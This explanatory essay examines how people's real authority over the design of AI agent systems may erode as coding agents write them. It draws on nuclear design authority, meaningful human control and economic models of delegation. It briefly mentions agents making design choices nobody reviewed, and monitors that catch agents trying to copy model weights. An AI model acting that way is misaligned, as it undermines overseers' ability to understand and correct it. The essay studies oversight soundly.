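# How human design authority over AI agent systems may erode as AI coding assistants build them

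## Agent systems, the software around the model, and how coding agents came to write it

An AI agent system is a language model together with the software that lets it act over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, calling other services and checking the results. Programmers used to write that software themselves. Since 2025 they have handed more and more of the writing to coding agents, which are agent systems made for programming, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. People set the tasks, then review and approve the results. The question of human design authority is whether those people still decide what the new agent systems are like or mainly approve what the coding agents decided.

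### The model and its scaffold

A language model on its own turns text into text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Everything an agent does beyond producing text depends on the scaffold, the conventional software around the model. When the model's output contains a request to run the tests, the scaffold runs them, adds the result to the text and calls the model again.

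Many engineers use "harness" to mean much the same thing. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. They treat "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms, with "scaffold" referring more to the structural code and "harness" more to the finished product. The term is new and loosely used. Böckeler (2026), in an essay also titled *Harness Engineering*, uses it for any tooling and practices that keep agents in check, including the documentation and structural tests of the project the agent works on.

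Scaffolds vary enormously in size. The scaffold of mini-swe-agent, a research system, is about 100 lines long. Claude Code's was roughly 512,000 lines in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source, according to the press reports that *SDAD* (2026) draws on. Barbaste and colleagues point out that mini-swe-agent's self-reported scores on a standard programming benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the scores are all self-reported and come from different models and dates, but it suggests that most of the code in a large scaffold serves purposes other than completing the task, such as safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extensions. Benchmark scores are little evidence of whether anyone chose those parts well.

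### What each part settles

The best survey of these design choices is Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents on twelve dimensions. Rombaut worked alone, using AI assistants to trace the code and checking their reports against the source. He left out Claude Code, whose source Anthropic does not publish, though Barbaste and colleagues later covered it from a copy in circulation. The study can show that working agents differ in design, but it cannot show which designs are better because Rombaut did not measure performance.

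The core of a scaffold is the control loop, which alternates between calling the model and carrying out the actions it outputs. The loop's design determines who picks the next step. In Aider, the user does, and the model never searches the project or opens a file that the user did not provide. Agentless runs a fixed sequence of stages and calls the model at set points. In nine of the 13 systems, the model picks each step.

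The loop also determines when the work ends. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that a turn in Codex ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool request, so the work counts as finished when the model reports that it is. Aider's scaffold runs the project's tests after each edit and sends failures back to the model, up to a fixed number of rounds. Agentless generates 20 candidate fixes by default and selects one by majority vote.

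Tools are the actions the scaffold offers the model, and they limit what the agent can do. Rombaut counted none in Aider, one in mini-swe-agent (a command line, which covers nearly everything) and 37 in Moatless Tools. AutoCodeRover gives the model eight tools while it looks for the cause of a bug. All eight only read or search, so the agent cannot change a file during that phase, even if the model's reasoning favours a change. Codex, by contrast, has a tool that lets the model ask for wider access during a session.

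Much of the model's information about its job comes from prompts and context files. The scaffold places standing instructions before the user's request and usually adds a context file from the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for working on it. If a context file contains an instruction to run the tests before saving work, the tests run only if the model complies, whereas code in the loop can run them regardless. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight scaffolds a quarter apart and found that developers were moving rules about behaviour from prompt text into configuration.

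The model is also limited by its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Long jobs exceed this limit. In the early-2026 versions that *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tested, Claude Code starts to summarise the conversation when the window is about 80% full, and Codex at about 90%. Rombaut found seven strategies for handling the limit among the 13 systems he studied. Mini-swe-agent crashes, Gemini CLI makes an extra call to the model to check whether the summary lost anything important, and Cline lets the model decide when to summarise. The choice matters because, if a summary omits a restriction that the user stated in the first hour, the model may no longer have it in the fifth.

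Memory is whatever a system keeps from one session to the next. Five of the 13 systems have none. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model can write lasting instructions into files that the scaffold loads into later sessions, so an agent's future behaviour depends partly on notes no person wrote. Codex uses two further models to extract such notes in the background from records of past work.

Permissions determine when the agent must ask a human, and Rombaut found no sign of a standard for them. Aider relies on the user to be present and review each edit. Gemini CLI checks every tool against rules that allow it, block it, or require asking the user. Cline's settings range from approval of particular command patterns to a fully autonomous mode called "YOLO". Five systems work inside a container, a sealed-off environment where mistakes cannot reach the host machine's files. The version of Codex he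 read restricts file and network access through the operating system. It also uses a second model to score each action's risk from 0 to 100, and the scaffold blocks anything above 80. A threshold of 60 would also have worked, with more interruptions and fewer risky commands.

An agent system's logging determines what people can find out afterwards. OpenHands stores each event permanently and builds the model's shortened view from those events, so a developer can replay the whole session. In Aider, a summary replaces the older messages, so the working history loses their detail. The difference matters when a team tries to find out why its agent deleted a file, which usually happens some time after someone chose the logging design.

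The last part is tests and evaluations, which are described in similar terms. Tests check the code that an agent produces and help determine which work it may hand over as complete. Evaluations run the agent system on a set of tasks and score the results, and developers use the scores to decide which changes to the scaffold are improvements. If a team's evaluations score only whether tasks are completed, a change that makes the agent ask permission less often can look like an improvement with no downside.

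The systems Rombaut studied are similar where the task requires it, since every agent that lets the model choose its next step needs some way to read, search, edit and run code. They differ in how they summarise, keep records and handle approval, where several approaches work. Some of that variety may be shrinking for reasons other than merit. Over a single quarter, Barbaste and colleagues saw convergence turn into imitation, as Codex copied Claude Code's names for hooks (points in the loop where users can attach their own scripts) word for word and shipped a tool to import Claude Code's settings. When a design spreads this way, at most one team designed it deliberately.

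### One change, from request to release

Code reaches a shared project through a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can inspect before it joins the main codebase. Suppose an engineer wants an agent system to retry failed commands and asks a coding agent to write the change.

| Stage | What happens | What a human can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The engineer describes the change, perhaps in two sentences | Whether to make it at all; how much to specify, such as the number of retries |
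| Agent's work | The coding agent reads the code, edits files and runs tests | Answers to its permission requests; whether to interrupt and redirect it |
| Pull request | The agent submits the changes with a written description | Whether to put the change forward, rework it or drop it |
| Automated checks | Servers run the tests and style rules, often with an AI reviewer | Very little now; people could decide earlier which checks exist and which of them block a merge |
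| Human review | A colleague looks at the changed lines | Whether to approve, reject or ask for something different |
| Merge | The change joins the main codebase | When to merge; in some projects, whether to override a failed check |
| Release | A new version reaches users | Whether to ship it, to how many people at first, and whether to withdraw it |

Most of the decisions are made at the stage in the second row. Two sentences about retries leave open whether a repeated command needs fresh permission, whether the log shows both attempts, and what the agent does when the third one fails. The coding agent has to settle each of these, even if only by leaving the existing behaviour alone. The engineer could have specified them beforehand and the reviewer could still catch them afterwards, but in between, a person who is not watching the session has no part in the decisions.

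Both moments are changing. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, told a conference in June 2026 that another instance of Claude now writes the prompt in most Claude Code sessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*). Cherny said that many mornings he finds pull requests for changes that Claude came up with and tested on its own. In those cases, no human makes the request, and the first human decision is whether to accept the change.

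At the other end, several Claude instances review pull requests for his team before a person approves them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in the company's retrospective analysis, automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real benefit, but a reviewer looking for bugs may have no reason to object to a retry rule that works as written, even if nobody on the team would have picked it.

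### From autocomplete to agents that build agents

The first AI coding assistants completed the line a programmer was typing. Chatbots came next, and from 2023 people at Anthropic used them to generate short snippets, which they copied into their editors by hand. The company released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and agents then began to edit whole files, run the code themselves and eventually pass hours of work to other agents. Anthropic estimates that in March 2024 its models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later they could complete tasks that take twelve hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than half an hour. The share was 25.6% for work that would take more than eight hours,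 as Axios reported in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). A model estimated those durations from a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their queries, so the overall trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. Programmers using autocomplete accepted or refused each line as it appeared, but those who give an agent an eight-hour job may see nothing until the pull request.

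A coding agent is itself an agent system, and its developers now build its scaffold, including the loop, tools and permissions, largely with the agent itself. Cherny told Lichtenberg's Fortune colleague on stage, "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code." OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes engineers using Codex to adapt the scaffold to a new model and to find faults in how it presented context to the model. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes another OpenAI team that had Codex write every line of a product, including its tests and internal tools.

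These accounts come from companies with an interest in how their own products are seen. *SDAD* notes that no audited study of who wrote Claude Code exists. Epoch AI, a research group outside both companies, analysed contributions to the Codex repository and found a shift consistent with growing help from AI, but warned that its estimates give only an upper bound on the time saved. The accounts agree that AI's share of the work is growing, which matters more at this point than the exact share.

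When a coding agent changes its own scaffold, it also changes how it will work on later versions. If it rewrites the scaffold's rule for summarising long sessions, for example, the next version follows that rule, including when it prepares the next change to the scaffold. People can intervene each time through the stages in the table, and they evidently do at both companies. OpenAI's engineers noticed strange behaviour affecting users and used Codex to find the cause. But the tool they use to inspect and repair the system is a product of earlier rounds of changes. Other developers also use these tools to build agent systems for other work, so the effect spreads beyond the coding agents themselves.

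Some researchers have deliberately taken people out of the inner loop of agent development. Lin and colleagues, whose work Barbaste and colleagues summarise, built a system that automatically revises an agent's scaffold using feedback from the agent's own runs. Starting from a single command-line tool, the system produced an agent that solved 71.9% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The resulting scaffold also worked with models from other families. The gains came from changes to the tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools. Changing only the system prompt, the part a person can most easily read and edit, did not produce them.

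## What design authority is

In nuclear engineering, a "design authority" is the entity responsible for the safety of a plant's design. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects every plant operator to have "a formally designated entity" in this role, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets*. The name comes from *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), a report by the IAEA's safety advisory group. A nuclear plant, much like agent software, is a complicated system that others keep changing after the people who first understood it are gone. It runs for decades, during which parts age, suppliers stop making replacements, and the original designers retire or go out of business.

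### The engineering sense

According to slides for a 2014 symposium of INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, the design authority's duties under INSAG-19 include maintaining knowledge of the design, recovering it if it is lost, and approving or rejecting changes. *Design Authority Capability* (2025), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says this body should have both responsibility for the design and the knowledge to maintain it. At a minimum, it should have "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is" and be able to reproduce the design calculations. Operators sometimes lose this knowledge. An IAEA technical document describes how poor control of changes erodes the original basis of a design until engineers have to reconstruct it for a plant that is already running.

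ONR also covers unrequested departures from the specification. If a supplier delivers something that departs from it, the design authority decides whether to approve the change. An operator may let a main contractor decide on minor departures, but the design authority is still told about every one and can overrule the contractor. A coding agent that chooses its own retry rule is in a similar position to the supplier, except that it may not be required to report the choice.

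The design authority does not have to do the design work itself. *Design Authority Vs Design Agency*, a passage from a US Department of Energy standard, separates the organisation that sets the requirements from the agencies that support it with design work. ONR likewise allows an operator to leave detailed knowledge of some systems to outside firms. The operator keeps overall responsibility and must remain an "intelligent customer", which means knowing enough to understand the firms' work and its implications for the rest of the plant. The INCOSE presenters, however, thought a plant's owner was unlikely to be "design capable" and asked how it could then approve somebody else's design. A team reviewing an agent's pull request has the same difficulty.

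The part of the nuclear industry's idea of design authority that is useful for software is the pairing of power over a design with knowledge of it. The rest fits less well, because it describes an office that keeps a design safe for decades under a regulator, whereas an agent's scaffold may change several times a day and usually has no regulator. The World Nuclear Association notes that definitions of the role vary even within the nuclear industry.

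### Four conditions

A design decision is a choice among workable alternatives that shapes how a system behaves or how easily people can change it later. A person or group has design authority over such a decision when they have the standing and the ability to settle it, so that the system is as it is because of their choice. That requires four things:

1. Right: others recognise that they may approve, reject or change the design.
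2. Knowledge: they know that there is a choice, what the main alternatives are, and roughly what each would lead to.
3. Influence: if they had preferred a different workable alternative, the system would have had that design.
4. Reversal: they can still change the decision at a cost they can bear.

A person has design authority over individual decisions, and can have more or less of it. For example, someone can have authority over what an agent is permitted to do but none over what it logs.

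The retry rule from the previous section shows why each condition is needed. Suppose a team always follows a contractor's advice on retries because it trusts her. She has knowledge and influence, but she loses her say if the team stops listening. A coding agent whose proposals the team always accepts is in much the same position, since nobody has given it the right to decide and the team could reject its next proposal.

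Design authority depends on knowledge as well as influence. An agent might ask an engineer to pick "optimistic" or "pessimistic" retries, and she might pick one without knowing what either does. Her choice would change the system, but it would not reflect anything she wanted from the design. A simple test of her knowledge is to ask her to name another workable option and say what it would have changed. She can answer without knowing every line of the code.

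Influence is harder to observe when the engineer agrees with the agent. If she likes the agent's retry rule, the record shows an approved change, just as it would if she had approved it without looking. The test has to be whether the system would now require fresh permission for each retry if she had wanted that. But her preference may come from the agent's own description of the change, which presents only one option and its advantages. She would then pass the test even though the agent did most of the persuading. Requiring her to know the alternatives helps only partly, because she may have learned of those from the agent too.

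Reversal is the most debatable of the four, because a bridge is still its designer's work even though she can't move it once it stands. But authority over a system's present design, unlike having made a past choice, requires being able to undo that choice, at least for software that stays in use and keeps changing, often in the hands of people who inherited it. Changing a retry rule might take an afternoon while it sits in one file and months once other programs depend on it.

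### Authorship, accountability and supervision

Design authority does not depend on who typed the code. An engineer who types out a retry rule that a chatbot recommended, without considering another, has hardly decided how retries should work. If she had specified the rule herself and had an agent write the code, the decision would have been hers, much as programmers have long left machine code to compilers.

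Making someone accountable for a system also does not give them authority over its design. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) observes that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold them responsible for the result. It adds that the law requires different amounts of control in different cases. Some forms of liability require little more than a causal link to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company could therefore be liable for harm caused by a retry rule that no one there chose.

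Design authority also differs from supervision of a running system. A person who answers an agent's permission requests decides whether a particular command runs. Whoever designed the permission system decided which commands trigger a request and what the supervisor sees when one does. An organisation could have people supervising every agent but nobody with authority over what those supervisors are shown. In nuclear plants, ONR requires the design authority to be independent of operations to avoid a conflict of interest, though it may recommend that the operators suspend work.

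### Meaningful human control

The closest idea to design authority in the literature on autonomous systems is "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners in that debate agreed that humans should stay in control of lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what control was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supplied one. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to affect what matters, as when the job is to push a button whenever a light goes on.

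They set out two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved and to the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They took the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It sorted its pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, because it was tracking the snow rather than the animal.

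Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what the system can do and might cause, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of it. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) later set out to resolve an ambiguity in the framework and make it easier to apply.

Tracking and the influence condition are both counterfactual, but tracking concerns how the system behaves and influence concerns how it got its design. A coding agent might, without being asked, build a permission system that responds well to its users' reasons, blocking what they would want blocked and adapting if their reasons changed. If one engineer also understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions hold, even though no human chose that design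 over another. Conversely, a team can debate every choice in a scaffold and still release an agent that fails to respond to many of the relevant reasons when it runs.

Tracing is also close to the knowledge condition but requires less. A new employee who reads good documentation may understand what a system does and what it might cause without learning that it could have been built differently. Neither tracking nor tracing requires that anyone be able to reverse a decision. Tracking also does not specify whose reasons count. The reasons may belong to operators, programmers or legislators, whereas design authority always belongs to a particular person or group.

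They argue that a person can control an action without being near it in space or time. The same applies to software design, where a person can settle a design through decisions made well before the agent starts work. They also describe cases where people each hold half of what is needed, such as programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, an engineer who ran the agent's session could know where its retry rule is weak, while the reviewer knows that the decision is hers but trusts the tests too much. ONR treats a design authority as the combined capability of several post-holders, which seems right for software teams too, but whoever has the right to decide still needs the relevant knowledge before deciding.

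### How someone can sign without deciding

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of how one person can keep the right to decide while someone else makes the decisions. The paper calls the right "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board they may hardly control.

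The model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent who works for her. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike, and at least one is bad enough that neither party would pick blindly. The principal studies the projects and learns what each is worth with probability E. The agent learns it with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite and gains B. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average she does better with his proposal than with nothing. What she gets in that case is αB, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how closely his favourite matches her interests. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

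E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her own study.

The agent effectively decides in (1 − E)·e of cases, although the principal signs off on all of them. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They are calculated with e fixed at 0.9 and B at 100, and they exclude the effort of study.

| | E = 0.8 | E = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed and decides | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Agent decides and principal signs | 0.18 | 0.63 |
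| Neither is informed | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Principal's payoff if α = 0.95 | 97.1 | 89.85 |
| Principal's payoff if α = 0.3 | 85.4 | 48.9 |

When the principal and agent have similar preferences, the principal loses 7.25 from the fall in E, and she is better off overall if studying less saves her enough time. When their preferences differ widely, she loses 36.5 from the same fall, more than two fifths of what she had. The agent's share of the decisions rises from 18% to 63% in both cases, so the congruence of their preferences affects how much losing real authority harms her, but not whether she loses it.

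In the model, E can also fall without anyone intending it. Being informed rather than uninformed is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. With α at 0.95, this falls from 52.5 when e is 0.5 to 14.5 when e is 0.9, so she has less reason to look when the agent is more capable. Overload has a similar effect, since a principal with many subordinates has to divide her attention among them. In Aghion and Tirole's words, she then "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Urgency lowers E further, because she checks a decision less thoroughly when it can't wait.

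None of this necessarily appears in the list of approvals. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often principals overrule their agents, which researchers can now try for code review. They warn that the count needs correcting, because an agent who expects a proposal to be refused may never make it.

In their basic model, an informed principal always gets the project she wants, but real reviewers can understand a change and still lack the time or backing to alter it. In an extension of the model, the agent starts work without prior approval, and the principal can stop him later at a loss to herself. She does so only if letting the project stand would lose her more. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that she loses 20 from a minor mismatch, 100 from a major one and 50 from stopping him. She then corrects only the major ones. If stopping him meant a loss of 120, which is outside the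 range they consider, she would correct nothing, even with full knowledge and an undisputed right to decide.

### What the model leaves out when the agent is an AI

Aghion and Tirole's agent is a person who responds to incentives. He gets some private benefit from his favourite project, such as experience or a better career, so he works harder at finding it when the principal is less likely to overrule him, and e rises as E falls. They consider this the main advantage of a hands-off boss, and the table above leaves it out. Suppose the agent's e rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when E falls from 0.8 to 0.3. With α at 0.95, the principal's payoff goes from 89.5 to 89.85, so his extra initiative makes up for her loss of control.

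How thoroughly a coding agent explores a problem depends on its training, its instructions and the computing time it gets. It has no career to advance, and there is no obvious reason why less checking would make it more thorough. If its e stays at 0.9 whatever the reviewer does, she loses control by stepping back and gains only time. That may still be worthwhile, but the usual management argument for stepping back doesn't support it.

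Congruence is a bigger problem. Aghion and Tirole take it as given, and the principal in their model knows its value when she decides how much to study. A team using a coding agent doesn't. The agent's choices may match the team's preferences closely on whether the tests pass and poorly on what the log keeps, and a new version of the underlying model may change both. If a reviewer believes that congruence (α) is 0.95 when it is 0.3, she expects to lose 7.25 by reading less but actually loses 36.5. To discover the error, she would have to study the agent's decisions, which she has stopped doing. Aghion and Tirole mention that a principal might improve congruence by training people or restricting what they may do. Context files and permission rules are attempts to do the same with agents, though a team still has to check whether they worked.

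Their principal also knows when she is uninformed, but a code reviewer may not. A clear description and passing tests can make her feel that she understands a change even though she missed its main decision.

The analysis of overload assumes that subordinates work on independent tasks, so it leaves out shared habits. Suppose a hundred programmers each have a one-in-ten chance of handling retries in a way their employer would dislike. If their errors are independent, about ten will do so, probably in several different ways, and colleagues may notice the inconsistency. A hundred copies of one coding agent could have the same average because all of them make the error one time in ten and none do otherwise. When they all make it, there is no inconsistency to notice, and people may mistake the habit for the normal way to handle retries.

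Copies of one model also add less as reviewers than independent reviewers would. Two reviewers who each understand 30% of changes will together understand 51% if what they miss is independent, but only 30% if they miss the same things. This matters for companies that use several instances of one model to check its work. Shared habits do make investigation easier, because a person who finds a bad habit in one copy has probably found it in all of them, and a single new rule may correct every copy.

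### Three hard cases

An architect signs drawings that her staff made. The plan of the building is still hers, because she chose a courtyard over a tower, knew what she was giving up, and could have had the tower. Her staff decided where the sockets went, and few people would mind if she didn't know why. Her position is close to that of ONR's intelligent customer, and it would be the same if software made the drawings. It would change if she couldn't tell the plan she was signing from other plans. The difficulty in agent systems is that major decisions, such as how long a log keeps its records, often look as minor as the placement of a socket.

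A manager who approves code he hasn't read has only formal authority over its design. He has the right to decide and can refuse the change, but he has no say in what it contains. Even if he would have wanted the system to get new permission before every retry, it would be no different, because he would not have known that the coding agent left this step out.

The verdict changes if the manager specified the permission rule beforehand and has good reason to trust a test that enforces it. He then has authority over that rule, but not over the choices he left open. The verdict also changes if a colleague read the code for him, in which case the colleague holds the authority or the two share it. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from the case where a superior deliberately steps in only on important matters. The manager could claim to be doing the latter if he had some way of knowing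 which changes were important.

The last case is a team that understands its design thoroughly but can no longer change it without too much disruption. For example, every customer's scripts may depend on the way the team's agent asks for permission, so a change could break them. A team that chose the design had authority over it at the time and has since lost most of it, while a team that inherited the design may never have had any. Either team can still use its knowledge to warn users and work around the faults.

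Coding agents may help in this case by reducing the labor a rewrite takes. A team that couldn't spare six engineers for a year might be able to spare one engineer and several agents for a month. The team could then reverse the old decision, but the agents would make many new ones during the rewrite. Whether the team ends up with more or less authority depends on how many of the new decisions it understands well enough to want something different.

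## What the share of code written by AI does and does not measure

Companies rarely count the design decisions that their engineers understand, or the ones that coding agents made alone. They instead publish the share of their code that AI wrote, which has risen fast but doesn't directly measure how much control people have handed over.

### The published figures

*When AI builds itself* gives the most carefully defined figure. In it, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Nolan (2026) collected several other figures for Fortune in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds a figure for GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects. That figure counts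 commits, which are saved sets of changes of any size.

| AI's share | Share of what | Date | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | Lines merged to production at Anthropic | May 2026 | Anthropic, from its own records |
| 90% or more | Anthropic's code including scripts and experiments | By mid-2026 | Estimate by the company's leaders, cited by Anthropic |
| 70–90% | Code across Anthropic | January 2026 | Company spokesperson, in Nolan |
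| 100% | Boris Cherny's own code | January 2026 | His post on X, in Nolan |
| 100% | Code of "roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher | January 2026 | His post on X, in Nolan |
| About 30% | Code at Microsoft | April 2025 | Chief executive Satya Nadella, in Nolan |
| About 29% | Python functions on GitHub, United States | January 2026 | Study in the journal *Science*, in Nolan |
| 4.5% | Public commits on GitHub, Claude Code only | 2026 | The Next Web |

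Google's announced share of new code written by AI has risen from 25% to 50% and then 75%. All the company and staff figures are self-reported, and all four companies sell coding tools or the models behind them. The *Science* study is independent of the companies, though its researchers had to infer which functions AI had written.

Even within Anthropic, figures for January 2026 differed. Cherny put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", while the spokesperson said 70% to 90%. A footnote in *When AI builds itself* explains how such gaps arise. The 80% figure covers only lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude, while the leaders' estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the lines not credited to Claude include files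 that other software generated automatically. The remaining fifth therefore isn't a count of what people typed. These distinctions are easy to lose, as in The Decoder's headline about the essay, which used "over 90".

### Lines, hours and decisions

A percentage also hides volume. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. (The essay's opening gives the same multiple against 2021–2025, a slightly different baseline, because output had already begun to rise in 2025.)

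Taken together, the two figures imply that Claude's share rose largely because it added code, and only partly because it replaced code that people would have written. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them her own, and now merges 800. If Claude wrote 80% of those, 160 lines remain, which is more than she merged before. This estimate is rough because it applies a company-wide share to one typical engineer, and because the 160 lines include generated files and some of Claude's work that the records missed. She probably types much less than she used to.

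Some of that added code does work nobody would have got round to. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude's help would not have been done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer overseeing the work estimated would have taken a person four years. Those fixes raise AI's share of the code just as a new permission system would, but it is hard to identify a decision that people used to make and lost because of them.

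Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later outside evaluation based on internal data and staff interviews, supports the same conclusion using a different measure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff with access to the best internal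 model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The pace of improvement in model scores thus roughly doubled, while lines of code rose eightfold and self-reported productivity rose twelvefold.

Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details could help others speed up.

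In a personal analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, METR researcher Thomas Kwa examined what the rise in lines implies about engineers' attention. If an engineer's other work has to keep pace with her coding, speeding up the coding can raise her output only up to a limit. For example, if the other work took half her day before, her output can at most double. An eightfold rise in lines means that the other work, including thinking about the design and reviewing changes, didn't keep pace.

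An engineer who stops typing code can still end up with less time to think about each line. Suppose that in 2024 she spent half of an eight-hour day typing code and the other half on thought and discussion, and merged 100 lines. She had 2.4 minutes of thought and discussion per line. If she now spends all eight hours on thought and discussion but merges 800 lines, she has 0.6 minutes per line, a fall of three quarters. Whether that matters depends on what the extra lines contain. Seven hundred lines of repetitive tests may involve fewer design decisions than ten lines of a permission system, and a line count doesn't reflect that difference.

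The share of code written by AI also does not count decisions that people make with AI and then type themselves. If an engineer types out a design that Claude recommended, AI's share of that code is zero. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic classified 14% as mainly planning or exploring and another 13% as producing analysis or prose. Measures of AI use can also overstate how much work people hand over. In the survey of Anthropic staff, employees used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it.

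### What it means for Claude to lead the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces an R&D (research and development) Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. The index comes closer to measuring design authority than the share of code does, because it rates who does the work rather than who wrote the text. It covers 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, according to Globaia, a site that charts AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rates the tasks from Slack messages and other internal records.

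In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work. That share was under 1% in February, then 1%, 3%, 12%, 14% and 22% over the next five months. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

"Leads" here means level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking automation task by task. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and the "human still makes calls and stitches things together". At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while the "human supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Level 5 involves little or no human participation. The level 4 description no longer mentions the human making calls, so a move from level 3 to level 4 is better evidence of a change in who decides than a rise from 60% to 80% in the share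 of code written by AI.

At level 4, a person still makes the request, watches the work, corrects it and approves the result. Her approval meets the first of the four conditions for design authority, which is the recognised right to decide. Her corrections can supply influence and reversal, if they reach the decisions that matter. But the definition of level 4 doesn't require her to know what the alternatives were. For example, two engineers might each ask Claude for a retry rule. The first reads the plan, notices that repeated commands would skip the permission check, and has Claude change the plan. The second sees that the tests pass and approves. Both tasks can count as level 4. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the index measures how much work the agent did, but not E, the probability that the person approving it is informed.

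Epoch AI also gave its own best guesses at ratings for the tasks at a typical frontier lab. As Globaia presents them, writing code and launching training runs are at level 4. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power are at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide. These ratings support the view that humans still set the direction. But decisions inside a scaffold, such as whether a retry needs fresh permission, fall with the level 4 tasks, because they usually come up while someone or something is writing the code.

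Claude gave the ratings, and staff checked a sample. Globaia reports that Claude and staff agreed exactly 59% of the time and came within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. Claude's higher agreement with staff may reflect how loosely people understand the levels as much as Claude's accuracy, and Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective".

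The 97% is less reassuring than it looks because collaborating and leading are only one level apart. If more than 90% of the work is at level 3 or 4, around 65% must be at level 3. If Claude rated a tenth of that level 3 work one level too low, the true "leads" share would be six or seven points higher. Errors the other way would lower it. The rise in the "leads" share from under 1% to 26% is too large for scattered mistakes of this kind to explain, though it could partly reflect a change in the records or in how the rater read them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

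The same release includes figures on oversight, but they are a poor measure of design authority. According to Mint, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second system, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week, of which around 50 reached a person. These monitors look for danger, such as an agent trying to copy a model's weights, rather than for design decisions that agents made on their own.

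### The compiler comparison

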